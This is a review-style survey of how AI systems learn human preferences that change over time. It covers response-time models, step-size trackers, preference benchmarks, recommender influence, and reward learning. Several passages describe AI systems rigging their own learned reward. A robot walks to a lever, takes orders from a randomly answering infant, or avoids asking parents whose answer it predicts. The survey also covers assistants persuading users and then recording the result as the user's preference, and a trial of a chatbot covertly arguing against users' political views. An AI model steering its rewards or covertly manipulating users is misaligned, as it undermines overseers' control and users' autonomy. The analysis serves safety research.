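Another remedy is to model how the person learns, which can make a beginner more informative than an expert. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, a person chooses between two actions without knowing that one usually produces an apple and the other usually produces a banana. Their first choice reveals nothing. But if they get an apple and then repeat the action, they probably like apples, and if they switch, they probably prefer bananas. This works even if the outcome is random and the choice makes no difference, although someone who knew this would reveal nothing. The observer has to record what the person got as well as what they did, because the inference depends on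 both.

The system's model of how people learn doesn't have to be exact. Giles and Chan varied a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how simulated people learn from delayed rewards. When its true value was 0.5, a system that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the right reward function a probability of at least 20%. But the simulated people learned according to the same family of models that the system used, and real people may learn in ways that family doesn't include.

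How much a system can learn about a person's preferences also depends on whether that person keeps trying the worse options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study "no-regret" learners, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. A system can easily learn what such a person likes best by assuming it is whatever they chose last. They prove that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on this guess is at most the learner's own total loss plus 1.

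But in general, nobody can recover the rest of the reward function. If someone orders tea every time, tea might be worth 1 and every other drink 0, or all drinks might be worth the same. They have no regret in either case, and no amount of data would show which is true. So preferences can also change without leaving a trace. Their preference for tea could fade to almost nothing over the years, and the record would look the same as long as they kept ordering it.

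Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result for a learner whose choices converge to the Boltzmann rule. This person goes on choosing worse options now and then, and the frequencies show how much worse they are:

$$R(a) - R(a') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P(a)}{P(a')}$$

The system can calculate these differences from the full record of choices, because early mistakes make up a shrinking share of it. If the learner's total error over $T$ choices grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the system's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. This requires that the system know $\beta$ and that the person have tried every option, and the zero point of the rewards is still arbitrary.

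The guarantee also assumes that the reward function never changes. Suppose someone rarely plays jazz in January and often plays it in June. They may have had a taste for jazz all along and needed a few months to discover it. Or they may have had no taste for it in January and acquired one by listening. Under the paper's choice model, people choose according to their current estimate of the reward. That estimate would be low in January and high in June in both cases, so the choices would be identical.

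Asking the person how much they enjoyed each record could help. If they were discovering a taste they already had, they should have enjoyed the first few records more than they expected to. If they were acquiring the taste, their enjoyment should have risen over the months. This assumes that their ratings mean the same thing in January and June, but someone who has heard a lot of jazz may well use the scale differently.

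### What response times add

How long people take to choose is another source of evidence. According to research reviewed in *ResponseRank* (2025), people use it to judge how strongly others prefer something, including when they bargain. Several recent methods rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In the model, evidence builds up noisily in favour of one option or the other while a person compares them. Its average rate, $v$, is the difference in reward between the options. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$, so a higher $b$ means more caution.

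The model predicts both what people choose and how long they take on average:

$$P(\text{choose the better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{time}] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The first formula is the Boltzmann rule, with $2b$ in place of $\beta$. Choices alone still reveal only a product, but the average time depends on $b$ and $v$ in a different way, so the two measurements together determine both. We can therefore return to Alice, whose salad orders fell from 95% to 73%:

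| | Salad's advantage, $v$ | Caution, $b$ | Orders salad | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |
| Now, if she wants salad less | 0.33 | 1.5 | 73% | 2.08 |
| Now, if she chooses less carefully | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

If her preference has weakened, she should take longer to choose than before. If she has become careless, she should choose much faster.

Response times can also help when a dataset pools choices from many anonymous people. Suppose 90% of people prefer reply A to reply B by 0.5, and 10% prefer B to A by 8. With $b = 0.5$, A wins 56% of the comparisons, even though people prefer B by 0.35 on average. We cannot tell from choices alone how strongly the minority feels, but the minority would decide about four times as fast as the majority.

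Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a method can recover the average preference in such cases, even if each person makes only one choice. The method gives more weight to quick answers and estimates $b$ from the fastest responses. They tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the target, the standard method already scored about 0.994, so the new method's score of 0.998 was only a small improvement. They calculated the target by fitting a model to each person's choices, so the test did not check either method against an independent measure of what people wanted.

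The proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious, but Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. If everyone in a dataset became more hurried, the method could be run separately on the earlier and later data, but people within each period would still need to be equally cautious. Response times also include delays unrelated to the choice, such as reading the options or putting down a cup of coffee, and the model needs an extra term for them.

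Response times can help a system predict the choices of people who were not in its training data, if it has several choices from each person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used data from 42 people who chose between gambles over snacks. They gave a language model 16 choices from people unlike those in its training data and had it predict further choices. The model was right 63% of the time when given only the choices and 71% of the time when also given the response times.

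Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified network that applies one fixed linear formula to everyone's choices cannot adapt to new people from choices alone. They call such adaptation "fundamentally impossible", but their proof does not cover other methods. Under their own choice model, a method that fitted each new person separately could learn how strong that person's preferences are from enough varied choices. Response times would still help such a method learn from fewer choices.

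Response times do not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either. The drift-diffusion model includes an assumption about the planner, that evidence builds up towards what the person wants. The man in the earlier heroin example would probably choose the drug quickly during a craving, and fitting the model would yield a strong preference for it. His response time would show how strongly he was drawn to heroin, but not whether he wanted it or the craving had overridden what he wanted.

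Both studies also treat each person's preferences as fixed. Neither tested whether response times can show that a real person's choices shifted because their preferences changed rather than their caution.

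## Can a system keep up with changing preferences without modelling their causes?

When Alice starts ordering burgers, several explanations may fit her orders equally well. A designer could keep the assistant's estimate of her reward function up to date without choosing an explanation. With this approach, called tracking, the assistant learns what she wants now but not her preference dynamics. Tracking needs far less data than the full procedure, which could take millions of transitions.

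### Step sizes

Suppose Alice rates a salad after every meal, and each rating $x$ is her current reward for salad plus random noise. A tracker keeps an estimate $m$ and moves it a fixed fraction $\alpha$, the step size, towards each new rating:

$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha\,(x - m)$$

If Alice's reward suddenly changes, the estimate is at first wrong by the full size of the change. Each update then multiplies the expected error by $1 - \alpha$. With a step of 0.1, the expected error falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 updates, since $0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$. With a step of 0.5, this takes 4 updates, since $0.5^4 \approx 0.063$. If the change came after 100 ratings, a plain average of all her ratings would need about 900 more.

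In return, the noise in a plain average dies away as long as Alice stays the same. A tracker with a constant step never settles, because the latest ratings always count. If the noise in one rating has variance $\sigma^2$, the lasting variance $v$ of the estimate satisfies

$$v = (1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2 \sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2$$

This is about 5% of $\sigma^2$ for a step of 0.1 and 33% for a step of 0.5.

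The best $\alpha$ depends on how fast Alice's reward changes. If it takes a small random step between ratings, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 is about right when the variance of those steps is 1% of the noise variance, and 0.5 is right when it is 50%. Choosing $\alpha$ is therefore a guess about how her preferences change, though a much cruder one than a transition function. If her reward swings back and forth faster than the estimate can move, as it might with hunger, the estimate ends up near the average of her rewards when hungry and when full.

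*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) uses a constant step size in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer watches computer programs that adjust their own settings to earn more reward. The observer moves its estimate in the directions the programs move, giving more weight to programs whose settings are close to the estimate, and adds random noise. Over time, the estimate visits each setting $\theta$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(\theta)}$, so the logarithm of how often it visits each setting gives the reward function, up to scale and an added constant.

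The method can follow a reward function that jumps occasionally, without knowing the probabilities of the jumps, because its step size never shrinks. Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse jumps that are slower than the observer's own movement, equally fast, and faster. Only slow jumps leave enough time to learn one reward function before the next replaces it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) again presents the method as a way to work out the objective of an adversary's sensors. Neither work applies it to people, who would have to reveal which small changes would please them more, and an ordinary choice reveals much less than that.

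### Forgetting old comparisons

Language model developers usually train on comparisons that people made over a long period. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to fit the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. It gives every comparison the same weight, so if preferences changed during that period, it treats the disagreement between old and new answers as noise.

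Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead multiply the weight of a comparison made at time $t$ by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A constant step size has the same effect, since each rating ends up with $1-\alpha$ times the weight of the one after it. The value of 0.95 that they used for $\gamma$ in several experiments therefore corresponds to a step of 0.05.

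Suppose the data cover 100 time steps and preferences change at step 81. Only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but with $\gamma = 0.95$ they carry 65% of the total weight.

To test this, Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, on data with simulated changes. In one experiment, they labelled the earlier comparisons with one automatic judge and the later ones with another. Their method beat ordinary DPO by up to 20% when the change came late and affected most of the comparisons, but the two performed about equally when the change affected 70% or fewer. In another experiment, the labels shifted gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn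 how preferences depended on the date, made no meaningful difference.

Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simpler setting where rewards are linear in known features. It requires enough comparisons at every time step and a known limit $B_T$ on the total amount of change. With $n$ comparisons, the shortfall in reward is at most of order

$$B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}$$

For a fixed $B_T$, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, whereas typical bounds for unchanging preferences need only 4 times as much. If people's preferences keep changing at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to the length of the record. The bound then gets larger as data accumulate, so it no longer guarantees anything.

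The method also discounts all comparisons at the same rate as they age. If each time step is a week, a comparison from a year ago keeps about 7% of its original weight, whether it reflects a brief liking for kale or a lifelong dislike of fish. A designer could set different rates for different topics, but would need to know which preferences tend to last.

A language model can also adapt without retraining if its prompt includes examples of the person's recent choices. In the simplified network that Sun and colleagues analyse, only the average of the examples affects the prediction, so their order doesn't matter. If someone's preferences had reversed, eight choices from before the change and eight from after would roughly cancel out. The designer would have to drop the older examples to follow the change, so the number of examples in the prompt is another kind of step size.

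### Learning from the first mistake

An assistant could wait for a complaint instead of adjusting gradually. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that keeps written notes on each user's preferences. It asks a question before acting if the notes don't cover a request, and revises them if the user objects to what it did.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, feedback after acting is necessary when preferences change. Suppose a user makes $T$ requests and their preferences switch at most $K$ times. An assistant that never uses this feedback can make a number of mistakes proportional to $T$. One that updates its notes after its first error following each switch makes at most about $K$ mistakes.

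The first half of the proof uses a user who wants tea until some randomly chosen request and coffee from then on, but always asks for "my favourite drink". Without corrections, nothing the assistant observes depends on when the switch happened. The best it can do is bring tea for the first half of the requests and coffee for the second, which is wrong about $T/4$ times on average, or 25 times over 100 requests. Over the same 100 requests, an assistant that kept bringing tea would make about 50 mistakes on average, and one that responded to corrections would make one.

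The guarantee of $K$ mistakes assumes that the user objects to every error, and that each objection reveals enough for the assistant to get everything right until the next switch. But someone who takes up a new diet may change their mind about breakfast, snacks and restaurants at once, and a complaint about breakfast reveals only part of that change. The guarantee is also useful only if $K$ is much smaller than $T$.

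The theorem's claim that feedback after acting is necessary also assumes that the assistant treats its notes as settled and never asks about a preference already in them. If the assistant asked before every tenth request whether the user still wanted tea, and the user answered truthfully, it would make at most nine mistakes after a switch, even if the user never complained. In the proof's example, an assistant that knew a switch was coming at some unknown time would have good reason to ask.

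When some requests are ambiguous, Liang and colleagues prove that asking first helps too. If a fraction $f$ of requests are ambiguous and the assistant can ask $k$ well-chosen questions about each, with $m$ possible answers per question, an assistant that uses both kinds of feedback makes a number of mistakes of order

$$K + f\,T\,m^{-k}$$

The experiment tested four assistants with simulated users, 40 in household robot tasks and 20 in online shopping. The assistants first learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the assistants learned again on the same tasks before taking a second test. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the assistants completed correctly.

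| Assistant | Robot, before change | Robot, after | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks first | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the robot tasks, the assistant that only asked questions before acting did worse after the change than the one with no notes. Its notes were out of date, but it had stopped asking because they seemed to answer each request. In shopping, the same assistant improved from 34.4% to 56.0%. Each product had three features and the assistant could ask only one question per task, so its notes may still have had gaps for it to ask about.

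Learning from corrections helped in both settings, though even the best assistant failed about 30% of the tasks after the change. The simulated users also gave unusually helpful feedback. In the examples Liang and colleagues print, a user who gets tea explains that they used to prefer it but now prefer coffee. A real person might drink the tea without saying anything. The researchers also acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

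### Tests of assistants whose users change their minds

The first sign that someone's preferences have changed is often an event in their life. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues give language models six months of conversation with a simulated user and ask which of five replies the user would now prefer. For example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but doesn't state her new preference in that conversation.

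The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time. When the models were wrong, they chose the reply that fitted the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread. However, the models' average accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty had nothing to do with change.

A further test with two newer models isolates the problem better. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra answered 27% of 200 questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised these figures to 49% and 69%. People can often infer the new preference without being told. Three annotators read the old preference and what the user had said about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions.

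Relying on recent evidence does not solve this. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with its ten most recent turns, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8%. To infer from a user's new job that they now prefer direct advice, a system needs some model of how jobs change people. A system that only tracks preferences lacks such a model, so it cannot detect the new preference until the user reveals it.

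Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, looked at what an assistant should do once it has reason to doubt an old preference. They showed people 500 conversations, asked which reply they preferred, and compared the answers with the behaviour of eight language models.

| | Preference still stands | Preference in doubt | Preference revised |
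|---|---|---|---|
| People choose the reply that acts on the known preference | 90% | 9% | 6% |
| Models write a reply that mainly does this | 83% | 59% | 52% |
| Models write a suitable reply | 83% | 37% | 48% |
| Models pick a suitable reply from four | 90% | 82% | 84% |

The models could usually recognise a suitable reply, but the replies they wrote themselves still tended to follow the old preference. Prompts that explained the possible strategies made the models generally more cautious, so they did better on doubtful preferences but worse on settled ones. Training was more effective: on four smaller models, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of suitable replies from 48% to 55.5%. A reward that also pushed the models' internal representations towards the strategies people prefer raised it to 65.5%.

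The human choices are also evidence against tracking preferences very quickly. After a user had revised a preference, only 26% of choices favoured a reply that simply adopted the new one, while 68% favoured replies that asked for more information, checked whether the old preference still held, or offered options.

Other benchmarks vary the kind of change. *EvoArena* (2026) updates preferences up to five times in a row, and *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes preferences that disappear, sometimes with no sign except fading interest. Most of these tests use invented users, but *AlpsBench* (2026) draws on real conversations with language models. It also finds that current models have difficulty with changing preferences.

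### What a tracker misses

A tracker uses its current estimate of a person's preferences as its forecast for next month. In the delivery-app example, the hidden Markov model's forecast for Alice depended on which page the app showed her. A tracker that put the chance at 91% after her three salads would forecast 91% for both pages, so it cannot compare actions by how they would change her preferences.

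It also can't distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. Suppose Alice has always ordered salad and then orders three burgers. With a step size of 0.5, the estimated chance that she orders salad falls from 100% to 12.5%, which is sensible if she has changed her mind but far too low if she has just had a bad week. With a step size of 0.1, it falls only to 73%, which is sensible after a bad week but too high if she has changed her mind. Since the three orders are the same in both cases, no step size suits both.

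*CAPTURE* (2026) tests assistants on distinctions of this kind. Its 480 simulated users include some whose preferences change abruptly, change gradually or alternate between two old ones, and some who hold two preferences at once, each for a different part of life. An assistant that updates after its first mistake would do badly with someone who alternates. It would also fail Alice, who asked it in advance to refuse unhealthy food. When she complained about the refusal, it would treat her complaint as a correction and delete her instruction. Asking her first might not help, because she would be answering while she wanted the burger.

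A tracker also cannot detect that the system caused a change. *CAPTURE* counts only what the user contributes as evidence of a preference. This rule stops an assistant from treating its own suggestion as the user's view, but it doesn't stop the assistant from persuading the user and then recording the result as the user's own preference.

Influence can even make a tracker look more accurate. Suppose Alice's reward for salad would stay fixed without the assistant's influence, but the assistant acts on its estimate, and her reward moves a tenth of the way towards that estimate between ratings. With a step of 0.1, the variance of the tracker's error is then 2.8% of the noise variance, compared with 5.3% if she were unaffected. But whenever a rating is too high by chance, the estimate rises, Alice's reward follows it, and her later ratings partly match the mistaken estimate. After 100 ratings,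 her reward has typically moved by about 0.5 standard deviations of the noise in a single rating, or about 0.8 with a step of 0.5.

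## How can the system's own influence be told apart from other change?

In the last example, the tracker looked accurate partly because Alice's reward for salad kept moving towards its estimate. We could not tell this from her ratings alone. To know how much of a change the system caused, we would have to know how Alice would have changed without it, and we cannot observe that.

The usual substitute is to compare people who received some action with similar people who did not. Platforms can search enormous logs for such people. But in an ordinary log, the system decided who received what based on what people already tended to prefer.

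### When the system chooses who sees what

Suppose a video platform wants to know whether chess videos make people keen on chess. It looks at 1,000 users who are not keen yet. Half of them are curious about the game and half are indifferent, but the log doesn't record which. Without chess videos, 40% of the curious users and 4% of the indifferent ones would become keen within a month anyway. The videos add 4 percentage points in both groups. (All these numbers are invented.)

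The recommender predicts interest well, so it shows the videos to 80% of the curious users and 20% of the indifferent ones. The table compares the results the platform would find in its logs with those it would find if it decided by coin toss whether to show each user the videos.

| Who decides | Keen after the videos | Keen without them | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommender | 184 of 500 (36.8%) | 56 of 500 (11.2%) | 25.6 points |
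| A coin | 130 of 500 (26%) | 110 of 500 (22%) | 4 points |

In the logs, the videos' effect looks more than six times as large as it is. The error grows as the recommender gets better at identifying curious users. If it showed the videos to every curious user and no indifferent ones, the apparent effect would be 40 points.

The error can also go the other way. If a diet assistant sends reminders mainly to people who have started to slip, its logs will show people eating burgers after getting reminders, even if the reminders help.

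A designer could correct for this by comparing only users for whom the recommender had the same inputs, since it can select curious users only through those inputs. But a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted score shows all of these users the same video, so none of them can serve as a comparison. As with coverage, the remedy is to make some choices at random, as in ADAPT, and to record the probabilities.

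Randomness may itself affect how people change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* analyses a theoretical model in which a recommender treats users' tastes as fixed, although they shift towards what it suggests. In this model, the recommender can polarise users' preferences when it relies more on its current estimates of what they like. Deciding at random a few times whether to show a video would measure that video's effect well enough. But a year with many random suggestions is a different experience from a year with few, so a designer can't assume that people would end up with the same tastes.

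### Compared with doing nothing

The coin toss compares chess videos with whatever the platform shows instead. To say that a system influenced someone, we also need something to compare the whole system with. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always takes an action that does nothing. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states a person goes through. The natural evolution of their reward function is the probability distribution of this sequence under the inaction policy, and a policy $\pi$ influences the reward function if it gives a different distribution:

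$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

In the earlier example, when Alice was worried about food, she had a 5% chance of being relaxed about it a week later if the assistant reminded her of her diet, and a 30% chance if it reassured her. Suppose the chance is 10% if the assistant does nothing. Her chance of staying worried for two weeks is then 81% if the assistant does nothing, 90% with reminders and 49% with reassurance. By this definition, the reminders influence her too, because they make her less likely to change than if the assistant did nothing.

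The definition applies to probabilities, so it rarely settles whether the assistant changed a particular person. Of 100 people like Alice, about 30 would relax after reassurance and 10 without it. The assistant therefore caused the change in at least 20 of the 30, but nobody can tell which ones.

It also ignores what the system was designed to do. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If its random actions happen to change people, it has influenced them. This seems right for measurement, since people have changed even if the system wasn't designed to change them.

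Defining what it means for the system to do nothing is harder, because a feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues list the baselines that researchers have used: posts in reverse chronological order (which may be the most common choice), a different recommender, random recommendations, or no platform at all. In one of their examples, they count ordinary news as the inactive choice and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

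The choice of baseline can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose 30% of a feed's users become keen on politics within a year, and that the figure would have been 27% with a chronological feed, 18% with random posts and 12% with no platform. The feed's influence is then 3, 12 or 18 percentage points, depending on the baseline. All three figures are correct answers to different questions. Someone deciding how to rank posts would want the 3-point figure, and someone deciding whether to let their child join would want the 18-point figure.

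For an assistant, doing nothing might mean refusing to answer, but a refusal can also influence the user. If Alice asks what to have for dinner and gets no reply, she will probably ask a friend or another assistant, or give up and order a burger in irritation. If she has used the assistant daily for three years, switching it off would show how she copes with losing it, not how she would have turned out if she had never had it. The formal definition doesn't help, because natural evolution begins wherever the model begins. If the model starts today, Alice's natural starting point already includes three years of the assistant's influence.

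Carroll and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties but still find the definition useful for theoretical analysis. They advise more caution about influence when an inaction policy is especially hard to specify. By that standard, an assistant in daily use calls for great caution.

"Natural" also means only that this system did not intervene. Without her assistant, Alice would still see advertisements, eat with her friends and get tired at the end of the day. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that scarcity pushes people towards whatever brings immediate relief, and that adolescents give extra weight to their peers' approval. They also point out that health services consider it legitimate to try to change a preference for smoking, because they see it as partly the product of misinformation and addiction.

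If an assistant stays silent while a teenager drifts into smoking, the teenager has followed their natural evolution, whereas an assistant that talks them out of it has influenced them. Influence can be beneficial, as Carroll and colleagues say of tutors and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to be influenced.

### Asking as an intervention

Coin tosses and baselines help only if the designer can measure what people want at the start and at the end, which usually means asking them. Kanwal and Tran collect decades of findings that the way a researcher asks affects the answer. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Answers also vary with the order of the questions and with whether people choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation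 is itself an intervention in preference formation".

Some of these effects may be temporary. If a survey asks Alice about her blood pressure and then about burgers, she may rate burgers lower because her health is on her mind, then rate them as before an hour later. Or the question may make her care more about her health from then on. A researcher could check by asking her again next week, but asking again could also influence her.

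In an experiment, both groups can answer the same questions on the same days. Comparing the groups then cancels out any shift caused by the questions alone, but not a shift caused by the questions and the chatbot together. For example, a weekly survey about diet might prompt people to discuss diet with the chatbot. The researcher can measure this effect by surveying part of each group only at the end.

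Outside experiments, the system itself often asks the questions. In a discussion under his two-part 2018 post *Reward function learning*, Stuart Armstrong argues that when an AI asks someone about their preferences, the AI learns about those preferences, the person learns about them too, and the person forms new ones. Armstrong thinks nobody can cleanly separate these effects, and that the third is essential because people's preferences are too incomplete and contradictory to be simply reported. The third effect is also how an AI could manipulate someone.

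A commenter objected that a well-designed system would have no reason to do so. It would ask the most informative question, and there is no value in asking a question whose answer it can already predict. Armstrong replied that this holds only if the system treats the answer as information. If its designers have programmed it so that a person's "yes" makes a plan the right one, it gains from a "yes" even when it fully expected that answer.

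### A robot that can choose its own task

Armstrong's post makes this distinction precise with a household robot that may be meant for cooking or for washing. The robot starts in the middle of a small grid. Two uncooked pizzas are one square above it, and a splatter of mud is one square below. A cooking robot scores 1 for cooking both pizzas, and a washing robot scores 0.5 for cleaning up the mud. Either way, the robot loses 0.05 for every turn until it stops.

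At first the robot doesn't know its task, so its reward is the average of the two. A lever one square to the left sets the task to washing, and a lever two squares to the right sets it to cooking. The robot's final score depends on the task it has at the end, applied to everything it did. Here are two of its options:

| Policy | Score as a cook | Score as a washer | Score the robot maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
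| Cook the pizzas and stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook the pizzas, walk to the cooking lever and stop | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The second policy is worse for both a cook and a washer, but the robot ranks it higher. The walk to the lever only makes the pizzas count in full.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process like this one riggable. Let $h$ be a complete history of what the system did and saw, and $P(R \mid h)$ the probability that the process gives to reward function $R$ after that history. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it will arrive at,

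$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, at the start and at every later point. With the levers it is not the same, because the robot can make it all cooking or all washing. The paper proves that a system with an unriggable process, if it maximises its expected score, never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. With a riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions always leads it to do so.

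In another version of the example, the levers are replaced by the robot's owner, who sits in the right-hand box and has already decided between cooking and washing. The robot considers both equally likely. It can now learn the owner's decision by going to ask, and the process is unriggable.

This is still not enough, as *Reward function learning* shows by adding an infant who answers at random. The infant sits in the left-hand box, one square closer than the adult, and the process accepts the first answer the robot gets from either of them. Each is equally likely to say cooking or washing, so the average is the same whomever the robot asks, and the process remains unriggable. But the trip to the infant is two turns shorter, which makes it worth 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for asking the adult, so the robot does better by taking its orders from the infant.

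The stronger condition, uninfluenceable, rules this out. It requires a fixed rule that links the facts about the environment, $\mu$, to the reward function, so that the robot's actions affect only how much it finds out about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The process with the infant fails this test because, when the adult wants cooking and the infant says washing, the task depends on whom the robot asks first, not just on the facts. "Do what the adult wants" passes, but so do "do what the infant says", "do the opposite of what the adult wants" and a process that never learns anything. The condition prevents steering, but the designer still has to choose a sensible target.

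A system can also steer what it learns by not asking questions. In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, a simulated robot chooses between a banker's reward, worth 10, and a doctor's, worth 1, and loses 0.1 per turn. It can ask either parent which career is right, and it knows that both would say "doctor". Until it asks, its reward is the average of the banker's and doctor's reward functions, so it asks neither parent and goes directly to the banker's reward. This scores 4.9 by the average, but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. An assistant built this way could avoid raising a plan with Alice because it knows she would object.

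Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by asking what it would have concluded if the system had followed some fixed policy. In their example, a system told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write that reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering if it is instead told to maximise what someone *would* have written had nobody switched it on. For Alice, this would be whatever she would have wanted without the assistant. The remedy therefore relies again on the do-nothing baseline and has all the same difficulties. It also requires predicting preferences in a history that never happened, and in the 2022 recommender experiments, the network that had to do this was generally the least accurate.

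Armstrong and colleagues say that an uninfluenceable learning process also requires a great deal of rigorous work in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Most developers, however, would want to be able to correct a system later. *Reward function learning* accepts that almost anything based on human feedback can be rigged to some extent, and suggests measuring the rigging and tolerating a little of it.

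Carroll and colleagues also use the word "uninfluenceable", but for a situation in which no policy can change the person's natural evolution. Suppose an assistant learns Alice's reward function once, before it has done anything, and serves that one forever. Its learning is uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense, but the situation may not be uninfluenceable in Carroll's, because the assistant could still change Alice a great deal.

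### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much an AI system changes people's views. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was an opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

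| | Shift in attitude, standard deviations (95% interval) | Shift in support for $1,500 a month, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never heard about it. The researchers had already added an economics story and suggested topics to every group's home page because so few people were reaching the subject.

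Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who heard the argument by dividing the effect on the whole group by 51 percentage points, the amount by which assignment raised the share of people who heard the intended argument. This gives 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The estimate assumes that the instruction could affect people only through conversations in which they heard the argument, which is plausible here. Directly comparing people who heard the argument with those who didn't would repeat the mistake with the chess videos, because people who chat about jobs and money give the chatbot more openings to make the argument and may also differ in their politics.

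People whose earlier chats suggested many openings heard the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for those with few, but their views shifted no more. The argument's rarity therefore can't be the whole explanation. The hints were also brief. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing may also account for some of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but many people in the covert group had heard their last hint days or weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 among those who had an opening in the final 24 hours and 0.059 among those who had one in the final week. This difference may reflect fading, though Velez and colleagues warn against a causal reading because people's own behaviour determined who was in these groups. An earlier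 test in the same study, in which people were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot, provides better evidence of fading. A chatbot that argued in favour of social media shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The comparison group had the same chatbot without the hidden instruction, so the trial measured only the instruction's influence. If twelve weeks with any chatbot changed how people think about work or government, all three groups would have changed together, and the comparison would not show it.

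### Other long trials

Several other recent trials lasted long enough to give some evidence about repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to set how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. They also randomly assigned whether participants discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. This design is useful for studying influence because giving people different doses of one behaviour lets researchers see whether its effect grows steadily or levels off as the dose increases.

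In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, and others used one personalised from either past conversations or a survey. People with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from those with the ordinary model. This could affect later measurements, since someone who tells an assistant more gives it more evidence of their preferences.

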